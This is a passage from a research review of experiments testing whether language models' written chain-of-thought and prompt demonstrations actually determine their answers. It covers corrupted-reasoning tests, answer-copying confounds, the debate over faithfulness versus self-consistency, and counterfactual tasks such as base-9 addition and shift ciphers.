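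*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that noise in the demonstrations mostly did not significantly reduce the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on GSM8K and a harder mathematics benchmark. The largest model, with 72 billion weights, did as well or slightly better with heavy noise. The paper suggests that such models may ignore the demonstrations and rely on abilities they already have. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures would be the same if the models processed the demonstrations, detected that they were faulty and then did not use them.

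The effect of errors in the demonstrations depends heavily on how many demonstrations there are. With four or five, *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* found almost no difference between correct demonstrations, ones with false rationales and ones with false answers. The result for false answers makes it less likely that correct answers in the prompt were compensating for false rationales. But with 40 demonstrations, false rationales cut accuracy by about half on GSM8K and on a task about dates. The paper's explanation is that knowledge from pretraining dominates when there are few examples. If that is right, the stability that Wang and colleagues found with eight demonstrations is partly due to using so few. As with the addition algorithm, though, halved accuracy alone can't show whether the models adopted the false reasoning or were just confused by it.

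*From Harm to Help* (2025) claims that models do take up particular content from demonstrations. It examines *reasoning models*, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, and reports that they often copied a demonstration's intermediate steps and even its conclusion when it shared much of its wording with the question. In one case, the demonstration was about splitting the digits 1 to 8 between two numbers to make their difference as small as possible, and it divided the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The question also used the digits 1 to 8 but asked about divisibility by 22. The model concluded that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions each add up to 18. The paper calls this copying and says the model ignored what divisibility by 22 requires. But 18 is correct if the number uses each digit once, because the digits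 total 36 and the number can be divisible by 11 only if the two sums are equal. The model could have worked out 18 from the question, so the number alone doesn't show copying. A wrong number that appeared in the demonstration and had no basis in the question would be much stronger evidence.

No one appears to have repeated the corrupted addition experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, or the random-label and invalid-rationale tests on the strongest models of those years. The Qwen2.5 models and the four that Dhaini and colleagues tested all date from 2024. Current models can add long numbers far better than Codex could, so they can rely more on what they learned in pretraining, which would reduce the effect of errors in the examples. They may also be better at following an explicit procedure, which would increase that effect.

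## Experiments that edit the model's written reasoning

A chain of thought is a more natural place to look for the cause of an answer than the demonstrations in those experiments, which came from researchers and dealt with other questions, because the model writes it for the question at hand. Researchers usually let the model write its reasoning, change that text, and then ask for an answer. For example, a model might write out the column method for 47 + 38, starting with 7 + 8 = 15 and ending with the answer 85. A researcher could cut the reasoning off halfway, change the 15 to 14, reword the text, or replace it with dots.

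### Four tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues made all four changes in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They tested an assistant model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of reasoning for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. Each change tests one way the written reasoning could misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and the researchers say no single test is conclusive.

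| Change to the chain | Inference if the result changes | Inference if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after a given sentence | The later sentences affected the answer | The model had settled on its answer before writing them |
| Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model rewrite the rest | The model is probably using its chain | The model may be ignoring its chain |
| Reword the beginning and let the model write the rest | If accuracy falls, the exact wording carried hidden information | The exact wording is not what helps |
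| Replace it with dots | If accuracy rises above the level with no chain, the model uses the extra tokens for unwritten computation | Extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of a chain |

For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after the edit. They summarised each comparison in a score that is 0 if the answer never changes and rises as it changes more often. These are the results for five of the eight sets.

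| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Correct without chain | Correct with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

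In one AQuA question, 30% of people in an invented population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. A helper model changed the 24% to 20% in the first model's written reasoning. The first model continued from there to 6%, which was not one of the options, and then chose 4.67%, although the correct option was slightly nearer to 6%. This is fairly direct evidence that it was using the altered text.

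The scores could be off in either direction. The helper model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so some unchanged answers may follow edits that weren't mistakes. Random sampling could have the opposite effect by changing answers even without a mistake, so the fair baseline is to let the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning after the original sentence.

For the other two tests, Lanham and colleagues compared accuracy. Rewording the chain left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every set of questions. Replacing the chain with dots gave no improvement over having no chain, and accuracy fell slightly on some sets. The original chain raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA but by less than 5 on every other set, so AQuA provides most of the evidence about where the benefit comes from. The test with dots also can't rule out hidden computation when the chain contains real sentences,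 since a row of dots is unlike most of what the model saw in training.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, writing a chain changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the model with 175 billion. On addition problems, whose difficulty they could control, the answers with and without a chain agreed more often for larger models and for easier sums. They attribute this to capable models already being able to answer confidently without the chain, which is the pretraining-knowledge confound.

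### When the question is enough

Suppose the researcher changes the carry in the chain for 47 + 38 from 1 to 0, and the model still answers 85. The unchanged answer is ambiguous, as it was with edited demonstrations. The model may have added the numbers in the question, corrected the mistake, or relied on an intact part of the chain. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make this objection to the mistake test in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that because a chain improved accuracy only marginally, the test cannot distinguish a model that follows its chain from one that follows the question.

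The question-only control addresses this. Let $A_{\text{intact}}$ be the model's accuracy when it reads an intact chain, $A_{\text{corrupt}}$ its accuracy when it reads a corrupted one, and $A_{\text{question}}$ its accuracy when it reads only the question. Two differences matter:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{question}} \qquad \text{loss} = A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{corrupt}}$$

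Garcia (2026) proposes in *The Last Word Often Wins* that researchers interpret the loss only after a statistical test has shown a meaningful gain. The following invented numbers show why.

| Invented example | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Intact chain | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Corrupted chain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gain from the chain | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Loss from corruption | 0.05 | 0.05 |

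Corruption lowers the score by 0.05 on both tasks. On the first task, the model could have scored 0.90 by ignoring every corrupted chain. It could equally have been using the intact chains wherever they helped, because corruption removed all their benefit.

On the second task, a model that ignored the corrupted chains would have scored only 0.10. On at least 80% of the questions, the actual model was right with a corrupted chain but wrong with no chain, so the corrupted text must have supplied something useful. That might have been the steps that were still correct, a correct final answer, or enough information to repair the mistake. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the small loss caused by the corruption that the chain was irrelevant.

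Some measures of faithfulness don't account for this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version of the dots test that replaces the entire chain with a single "..." and gives a score of 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. This is almost the question-only condition, so a model that can answer from the question alone will score 0 whether or not it used the original chain. This version also classifies individual chains as faithful or unfaithful, whereas Lanham and colleagues, who introduced the test, used dots to look for hidden computation.

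The control has to give the model the same opportunity to write reasoning as the test does. Garcia found that Qwen 2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights, correctly answered 6% of a set of GSM8K problems from the question alone, but 49% of another sample when it could write its own reasoning first. If the model has to answer as soon as it has read the edited chain, the control should have it answer from the question alone. In the mistake test by Lanham and colleagues, the model goes on writing and could start the problem again, so the control should also let it write before answering.

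A small gain in accuracy also doesn't prove that the chain had no influence. On LogiQA, the chain improved accuracy by only about one point, but the truncation score was the second highest, after AQuA's. The chain must have changed many answers, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Garcia's rule would exclude LogiQA, even though the model's answers clearly depended on the chain. Comparing answers question by question, rather than comparing overall accuracy, avoids this problem.

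Some evidence suggests that models do repair mistakes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave the right final answer after corrupted thinking. Such cases still occurred when the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted text, especially with larger models. Those models could not have gone back to the question, but written reasoning often repeats much of the question, so removing it may not remove all the facts in it.

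### The line that states the answer

A chain of thought usually ends with the answer, and a model that reads the finished chain may just copy it. Garcia tested this with GSM8K problems and their reference solutions, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia replaced plus signs with minus signs, raised numbers by one, and made similar changes to every eligible step in the first, middle or last third of the chain.

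Qwen 2.5-3B scored 97% with intact reasoning chains. It scored 98% when the first third was corrupted, 97% when the middle third was corrupted, and 21% when the last third was corrupted. Most of that 76-point drop came from corrupting the stated answer, not the calculations before it. When Garcia removed only the line stating the answer and repeated the test, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, slightly less than the 6.3 points lost from corrupting the middle third. Without this second test, the results would have suggested that the last reasoning steps mattered most.

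The paper describes this as a matched comparison on 300 problems, but its tables report 0.760 for a set of 100. The measured difference is so large that this mismatch in set size hardly affects the conclusion. The model may have been able to redo the last calculations from the intact earlier steps, so the small remaining loss doesn't mean that those calculations are unimportant.

Garcia also built 60 artificial problems whose chains introduce the necessary quantities early and never restate the answer. Corrupting the first third of these chains reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%. The same procedure therefore has its largest effect at the beginning of one kind of chain and at the end of another.

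Another experiment independently varied the quality of the reasoning and of the stated answer. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5-3B on 300 problems in each condition.

| | Right answer stated | Wrong answer stated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The stated answer clearly matters more than the calculation, but the paper's conclusion that models ignore the calculation whenever an answer is stated is too strong. When the stated answer was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40%. The reasoning seemed unimportant only when the stated answer was correct and the model could copy it.

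The top right-hand condition, correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, separates the two influences most sharply. Garcia ran it on several models.

| Model | Problems | Gave the correct answer | Gave the stated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 500 | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100 | 41% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100 | 93% | 6% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100 | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 52% | 48% |
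| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100 | 94% | 1% |

The 3B and Qwen3-14B results come from a version with a more forceful wrong ending. With that ending, Qwen 2.5-7B got none of 200 problems right. Garcia reports that it gave the stated wrong answer every time, but that count treats −520 as a match for 520. With exact matching, it gave the stated wrong answer 30% of the time.

Wrong endings often misled the small models but hardly ever misled the 32B model. The 32B model was right on 93% of the 70 problems that it could not solve from the question alone, so it must have used the correct steps. It is less certain that size explains the difference between the models. Results for the three 14B models range from 6% to 48%, partly because they were not all given the same test, and there is only one 32B model. Garcia acknowledges that larger models may also receive training that makes them more sceptical of wrong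 statements.

Training to follow instructions is not the main reason a model repeats an answer given to it. Garcia tested a version of Qwen 2.5-7B without instruction training, and it gave the stated wrong answer 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the instruction-trained version. The position of the wrong answer does matter, since the instruction-trained model repeated it in only 2% of cases when Garcia moved it to a heading before the question.

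The reasoning could still have been useful when the model wrote it. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B at different points in its own chains and asked for an answer. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the complete chain, so the model did not have most of these answers ready at the beginning. Copying became a problem once there was a finished chain to read, even if the model had written it. When given its own correct steps with a wrong answer attached, the model repeated the wrong answer 69% of the time.

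Garcia recommends three controls for studies of this kind:

- Measure question-only accuracy, and check that the chain improves on it significantly.
- Record where in the chain the final answer appears.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the answer always appears in the same place, the researcher should also repeat the test with it removed, though removing it can have side effects. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a promise to verify the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral replacement still cut its accuracy with uncorrupted steps from 61% to 27%. The clearest 7B result therefore comes from 76 problems, selected afterwards, that the model solved both with and without the answer line. On these, corrupting the last third of the reasoning reduced accuracy by 0.974 with the answer line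 and by 0.105 without it.

The paper is a preprint by a single author. It tests open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics, and the effect was nearly absent in the largest of them. The results are a good reason to add the controls to any new study, but they can't show how much the confound affects much larger models.

The copying problem affects the older results less directly than Garcia suggests. Garcia presents one part of the paper as a replication of the GSM8K procedure used by Lanham and colleagues, but they did not use GSM8K. In their mistake test, the model rewrites everything after the mistake, including the stated answer, so there is normally no old answer line left to copy. Their truncation test is more vulnerable to copying. They note that the model almost always states its answer in the final steps, and on AQuA the answers rarely matched the original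 until the last two sentences. Some of those late matches may come from copying. The chain still influenced the answer, but the test can't show which sentence contained the decisive calculation.

### Reasoning models

Lanham and colleagues used a model that wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning before answering. Reasoning models write far more, and much of their training rewards them for reaching correct answers through written reasoning, so the older results may not apply to them.

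*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) scores 16 models on how often their answers depend on an individual reasoning step. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, scored below 18%. Two DeepSeek-R1 models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, scored 91% to 93% on GSM8K but only 36% to 40% when judging whether a text was positive or negative. The paper calls the general-purpose models' reasoning decorative and attributes the high scores to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for success.

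That may be right, but a strong model that can solve GSM8K problems without a chain would get a low score for that reason alone. A fair comparison requires a question-only score for each model. A low score for single steps could also reflect redundancy among the steps. The same DeepSeek models scored very differently on the two tasks, which suggests that a model's dependence on the chain varies with the task.

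*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses a helper model to paraphrase the reasoning or to add one plausible but wrong step. The helper must stop its paraphrase before the final answer, which reduces the risk that the tested model copies the answer. But the helper is given the original problem, so it could correct an error while rewording the text. For this reason, Lanham and colleagues withheld the question from their paraphrasing model.

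Which text is edited also matters. Some reasoning models produce a long stretch of thinking and then a tidier solution. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) repeats part of its experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but edits the numbered steps that follow the thinking. If the model can still see the thinking, it can get the answer from there, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence of whether the thinking mattered. The model also solved only 38.5% of the GSM8K problems in this set-up, compared with roughly 85% in DeepSeek's public results, so it was not working under its usual conditions.

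None of these studies repeats all four tests on a leading model of 2026. Outsiders would find that difficult because they would need control over the reasoning text. Garcia left out closed models such as GPT-4o because their standard system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's text, often prevent researchers from inserting a conflicting chain of reasoning.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

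Better controls can show more clearly what an answer depends on, but Parcalabescu and Frank argue that no such test measures faithfulness, because the tests compare a model's outputs without examining the process that produced them. They say the tests measure *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together across related inputs. A faithful model should pass such a test, they say, but passing doesn't establish faithfulness, because different internal processes might produce the model's answers and its explanations.

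They add that a single edit can show an explanation is unfaithful by exposing an inconsistency, but a finding that it is faithful is always provisional, because a model that has passed every test so far may fail the next. They compare this to a police interrogation, in which a suspect can keep a story straight for hours.

They ran eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results varied widely. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the smallest Llama 2 model passed as faithful on 1% to 65% of examples, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 0% on the truncation, mistake and dots tests and 100% on the paraphrasing test.

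The GPT-2 result is less damaging than it looks. A model that never changes its answer in response to edits will score 0% on the first three tests, which count an unchanged answer as a failure, and 100% on the paraphrasing test, which counts it as a success. Lanham and colleagues designed the tests to detect different failures, so there is no reason to expect the scores to agree. The spread does show that no single test is a general measure of faithfulness.

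Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, defend the older name. If changing part of the input changes the model's output, they reply, the researcher has learned something true about its reasoning process, namely that it depends on that part of the input in this context. The researcher can then check whether the explanation reflects the dependence. (Both groups also propose finer measures of their own, which use token probabilities or the contributions of individual tokens.)

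In one of their examples, Llama 2 had to decide whether a description of a carriage pulled by four horses contradicts the statement that the horses are scrawny. When the researchers described the horses as "joyous", the model's probability of a contradiction rose from 24% to 94%, and the model explained that joyous horses are not scrawny. The word affected the answer and appeared in the explanation, but it is unknown whether the model inferred anything about the horses' weight from their mood or reacted to the word in some other way.

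Siegel and colleagues are right about the dependence. Parcalabescu and Frank go too far when they say that such tests give no insight into a model's inner reasoning, since any correct account of the mechanism has to explain why the answer changed. But they are right that showing a dependence falls well short of describing the process. Garcia's experiments illustrate this. A model that copies "The answer is 85" depends on its chain of thought, and so does one that works through the carry, but the written steps describe only what the second model does.

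Siegel and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish between whether an answer depends on the written reasoning and whether a reader can learn from the reasoning what produced the answer. A model might depend heavily on its chain while using the words in a way that no human reader would recognise. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a test of dependence should be called a test of faithfulness. "Dependence on the chain" would be a more accurate name for what the truncation and mistake tests measure.

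Parcalabescu and Frank are also right that unchanged answers are ambiguous. Even plainly wrong written reasoning is weak evidence about what happened inside the model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on written solutions swapped between unrelated problems. The models never produced a valid solution, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training. The written solutions could not have been correct derivations of those answers, but the paper warns against concluding that the models did no useful reasoning internally.

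Parcalabescu and Frank expect progress to come from examining a model's internals, as a lie detector looks for signs that a suspect can't easily suppress. Siegel and colleagues cite a method that used a model's activations to identify when it gave an answer it "knew" to be false. But later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues conclude that robust measurement may need both kinds of test.

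## Tests in which the familiar procedure gives the wrong answer

When an experimenter corrupts a demonstration or a chain of thought, the correct answer to the question stays the same, so a model can be right without using the edited text. A counterfactual task prevents this by stating a changed rule in the prompt, under which the memorised procedure gives the wrong answer.

### Adding in base 9

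Ordinary numbers are in base 10, where each column is worth ten times the one to its right. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, we start with the right column, where 7 + 2 makes nine. Base 9 writes nine as 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we again write 0 and carry 1. The answer is 100, while the familiar base-10 procedure gives 89.

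The wrong answers are as useful as the right one, because different mistakes lead to different numbers.

| Answer to 27 + 62 in base 9 | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| 100 | Adding by columns and carrying at nine, or converting to base 10 (25 + 56 = 81) and converting the sum back |
| 89 | Ordinary addition |
| 81 | Converting to base 10, adding, and forgetting to convert back |
| 80 | Adding in base 9 but losing the carry from the right-hand column |
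| 90 | Carrying out of the right-hand column but not out of the next one |

If a model often answers 89, and also gives the ordinary sum on other questions, it is probably using ordinary arithmetic. As with the corrupted addition algorithm, a low score alone would not show this. The choice of numbers also matters, because a small error in base-9 addition can look like ordinary addition. For example, 47 + 38 is 86 in base 9, only one more than the ordinary answer of 85.

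Even if a model asked to add in base 9 consistently gives the ordinary base-10 sums, this doesn't show how it got them. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so the model may have memorised many of the individual answers. It may also have missed the instruction to use base 9, which would be a reading error rather than an arithmetic one.

### Eleven tasks with a changed rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this design to 11 tasks, including addition, programming, logic, drawing, music and chess. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. For addition, they used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base and kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. A model that always added in base 10 would score zero in the other bases.

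To find out whether a model had understood the changed rule, the researchers added a *comprehension check*, a much simpler question that depends on the same rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. For programming, they invented a version of Python that counts the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, and asked for item 4 of "qrstu". The answer is "t" under the new rule and "u" in ordinary Python.

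The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks when it reasoned step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | Count from 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Locating three objects in a room | Compass turned by 180° | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
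| Completing a set in the card game SET | Reverse the rule for one attribute | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 did little better than guessing there. On most tasks, the models still did better than chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

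The comprehension check makes the GPT-4 results much easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 passed the programming check only 26% of the time, so it may have scored 11% on the changed task just because it didn't understand the new rule. But passing the check is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may apply a rule correctly in a one-step question and then stop applying it halfway through a long program.

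These scores are now out of date, and even at the time they depended heavily on the prompt. When Wu and colleagues added correct worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 67% with two examples and 88% with sixteen. In base 8 it reached 99.9%, the same as in base 10. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained in the other bases, but most of the original gap in base 9 can't have been a fixed inability to add in that base, because the examples did not change the model's weights.

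### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A drop could simply mean that the changed task is harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 needs an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. In the music task, a model had to name a given note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. It could recall the tune in its usual key and then shift the note, but that takes two steps instead of one.

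Difficulty doesn't fully explain the scores, however. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11, but 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16. Base 16 should be harder than base 11 because it needs six extra digits, written as letters. But bases 8 and 16 are both common in computing, and the scores followed how common a base is more closely than how complicated it is.

PaLM-2's results are another argument that difficulty alone doesn't explain GPT-4's errors. With the compass turned by 180°, PaLM-2 placed all three objects correctly in 91% of rooms, compared with 84% under the usual directions. GPT-4 did better than PaLM-2 under the usual directions but fell to 9% when the compass was turned. The rotated task can't be inherently hard if a weaker model does it well. The two models may have learned different conventions in training, or GPT-4 may have a stronger tendency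 to use the usual directions.

Wu and colleagues also point to the drop in accuracy on longer sums as a sign of memorisation. When the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10, but from 39% to 15% in base 9. A constant error rate per column would produce much the same drop in base 9. A model that gets two columns right 38.6% of the time should get four right about 14.9% of the time, and GPT-4 got 14.6%. Accuracy in bases 11 and 16 fell faster than this, so a constant error rate doesn't explain the results in every base, but a steep decline alone doesn't prove memorisation.

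Changing a problem's wording while keeping its structure controls for difficulty more neatly. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) described small causal networks, stated that someone had intervened on one of the variables, and asked which causal links remained. In one version, the variable names evoked familiar causal facts that pointed to the wrong answer. On the simplest network, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.57 with these names and 0.90 with names from the same source that did not mislead. GPT-4's score hardly changed, going from 1.00 to 0.97. The logic was the same in both versions, so the names must have made the difference, although each score comes from only 15 sets of names and is quite uncertain.

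### Errors that match the usual answer

The base-9 accuracies don't separate answers like 89 from other mistakes, but O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) do so in *MATHEMAGIC*. They take single calculations from the GSM8K solutions, such as 15 + 4 = 19, and change the rules of arithmetic in one of nine ways. A program generates the problems at test time, choosing the calculations and details of the rule at random, so a model can't have seen the answers in advance.

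These are the nine changes, applied to 123 + 10, which is normally 133.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Plus means multiply | 1230 |
| Swap the digits 1 and 2 in the question and the result | 133 |
| Reverse the digits in the question and the result | 223 |
| Move the last digit to the front in the question and the result | 331 |
| Add 5 to the result | 138 |
| Make the result negative | −133 |
| Take the remainder after dividing by 11 | 1 |
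| Replace the first number with the cosine of 60° | 10.5 |
| Write the result in base 8 | 205 |

The problem in the second row can't show which rule a model used. Swapping the digits turns the sum into 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping them back in the result gives 133, which is also the ordinary answer. About 20% of the test problems were like this, so a model that always did ordinary arithmetic would score about 20% here, compared with zero on the base-9 test.

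O'Brien and colleagues gave models up to 512 examples of the changed rule, and either stated the rule as well or left the models to infer it. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over all nine changes.

| Model | 8 examples, no rule | 512 examples, no rule | Rule, no examples | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 47% | 71% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41% | 51% | 82% | 82% |
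| GPT-5-nano | 61% | 65% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 87% | 84% | 96% |

The large models could mostly follow a changed rule once they knew it. GPT-5 hardly ever failed when given the rule and plenty of examples. It dates from 2025 and is the newest model in any of these studies, so they provide little evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would do. The problems also differ from those used by Wu and colleagues, so the scores don't measure how much models have improved since GPT-4.

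O'Brien and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5 72B's wrong answers into those that matched ordinary arithmetic, those that matched neither rule, and those in an unreadable format. With more examples, the model usually gave fewer answers that matched ordinary arithmetic and more that matched neither rule. This suggests that it stopped ignoring the new rule and began applying it badly.

A model can give the ordinary answer for reasons other than habit. The standard instructions in this test include the sentence "Always answer using decimal numbers only." If the rule then calls for a result in base 8, a model might reasonably write 133 instead of 205. It would be following one instruction and breaking another, but the scoring would count its answer as a return to ordinary arithmetic. A sample prompt in the paper has a similar problem: it swaps the digits 1 and 7 and gives 10 × 3 as 210, although the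 rule as defined gives 270. Such ambiguities could account for some of GPT-5's errors when it had the rule but no examples, and would help explain why examples raised its score by 13 points.

A model can also give right answers without using the new rule. One of the changes rotates the digits of each number, but rotating 52 by two places gives 52, so the ordinary answer is often correct. Qwen2.5 72B scored about the same on this change with no examples as with 512, and did worse when the prompt stated the rule. O'Brien and colleagues infer that the model had never learned the rotation and was giving the ordinary answer. Wu and colleagues avoided this difficulty for addition by leaving out every problem on which the two rules give the same answer.

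### Likely answers, memorised shifts and hard steps

Shift ciphers make it possible to study familiarity and difficulty separately. With a shift of 3, for example, "FDW" decodes to "CAT". A large shift is easier than it looks because the alphabet wraps around. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. If $k$ is the shift, the smallest number of places to move is

$$\min(k, 26 - k)$$

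This is largest when $k$ is 13. A shift of 13 should therefore be the hardest to decode, but it is also by far the most common on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. Accuracy should be lowest at 13 if it depends on difficulty, but should peak there if it depends on memorisation.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on all 25 shifts. They also varied the word the model had to recover, from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how likely each word was. All the words were seven letters and two tokens long.

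With a prompt that asked for one letter at a time, GPT-4 decoded 32% of the words on average. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, and recovered towards 25, as the formula for difficulty predicts. At 13 it jumped. Likely words also came out right more often than unlikely ones. Prabhakar and colleagues confirmed the three effects with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors together change the odds of a correct answer:

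$$\text{log odds of correct} = a + b_1 P + b_2 F + b_3 \min(k, 26-k) + b_4 k + b_5 Q$$

Here $P$ is the log probability of the right answer, $F$ is how common the shift is in a large collection of web text, and $Q$ is the log probability of the coded word. The first four factors had statistically significant effects. They conclude that GPT-4 was reasoning, but noisily, and that it also drew on memory and was biased towards likely answers.

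Memorised procedures for the common shifts could explain the earlier results with these ciphers, but they would not by themselves make accuracy fall gradually as each letter has to be moved more places.

Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters that GPT-4 wrote step by step with its final answer, using 100 words in each condition.

| Shift | Word to recover | All written letters correct | Final answer correct |
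|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Likely | 26% | 53% |
| 13 | Likely | 16% | 70% |
| 4 | Unlikely | 21% | 8% |
| 13 | Unlikely | 16% | 26% |

At a shift of 13, the letters in the model's written steps were less accurate than at a shift of 4, but its final answers were more accurate. The advantage at 13 therefore doesn't come from more accurate steps. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model has a second route at this shift, directly from the coded word to the answer.

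Likely words can't establish this on their own, since a model that has decoded most of "mariner" can guess the rest at any shift. The nonsense words are better evidence, because correcting them towards a real word would only do harm. GPT-4 still recovered 19 of them from faulty letters at a shift of 13, but only one at a shift of 4. These two shifts may not be typical of the rest, because Prabhakar and colleagues also report that final answers were generally less accurate than the written letters, and in these counts that is true only of unlikely words at a shift of 4.

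The bias towards likely words makes errors harder to interpret. A model might write the letters S, T, A and Z and then answer "STAY". That error comes from the bias towards a familiar word, not from a memorised decoding method. Similarly, a model might write 89 after "27 + 62 =" because 89 is the most likely continuation, without doing any addition.

Prabhakar and colleagues also replaced the letters with numbers but kept the problem otherwise the same, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. This means it could do the shifting, and its failures with letters must have come from working with the alphabet. A researcher who had tried only the letters might have concluded that GPT-4 lacked the general method.

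Sometimes the wrong letters matched a particular wrong rule. When the shift was 20, the correct methods were to move back 20 places or forward 6. GPT-4's mistakes included many letters produced by moving forward 20 places, which mixes up the two methods. This is a familiar slip in applying a real method, quite different from returning to a memorised answer.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

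Researchers disagreed about this problem when they tested whether language models can reason by analogy. In a typical puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the model has to change i j k l in the same way, to i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved puzzles like these and several other kinds of analogy without any training on them.

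Damian Hodel and Jevin West repeated the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, as did Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse than with the normal alphabet. According to Webb, Holyoak and Lu, these critics took this as a sign that the models' success on ordinary puzzles depended on the puzzles' similarity to the training data.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled puzzles also require counting. One of their alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t n. In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, where m comes two places after v in the shuffled alphabet. The model has to change k w b f in the same way, to k w b t. This requires finding positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were known to do badly, so a model could understand the analogy and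 still miscount.

They therefore let GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code to look up the positions of letters, and it then did about as well as people. It made 50 errors on 120 puzzles (58% correct). Without code, it did significantly worse than people.

The results on one set of puzzles fit the counting explanation especially well. GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a letter two places further on, and it got nine out of ten wrong even with code available. In those nine, it assumed a gap of one instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the gap and got the answer right.

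They also checked whether the model had already seen the puzzles, which the critics had published before GPT-4's training data ended. The results were nearly the same with a newly shuffled alphabet.

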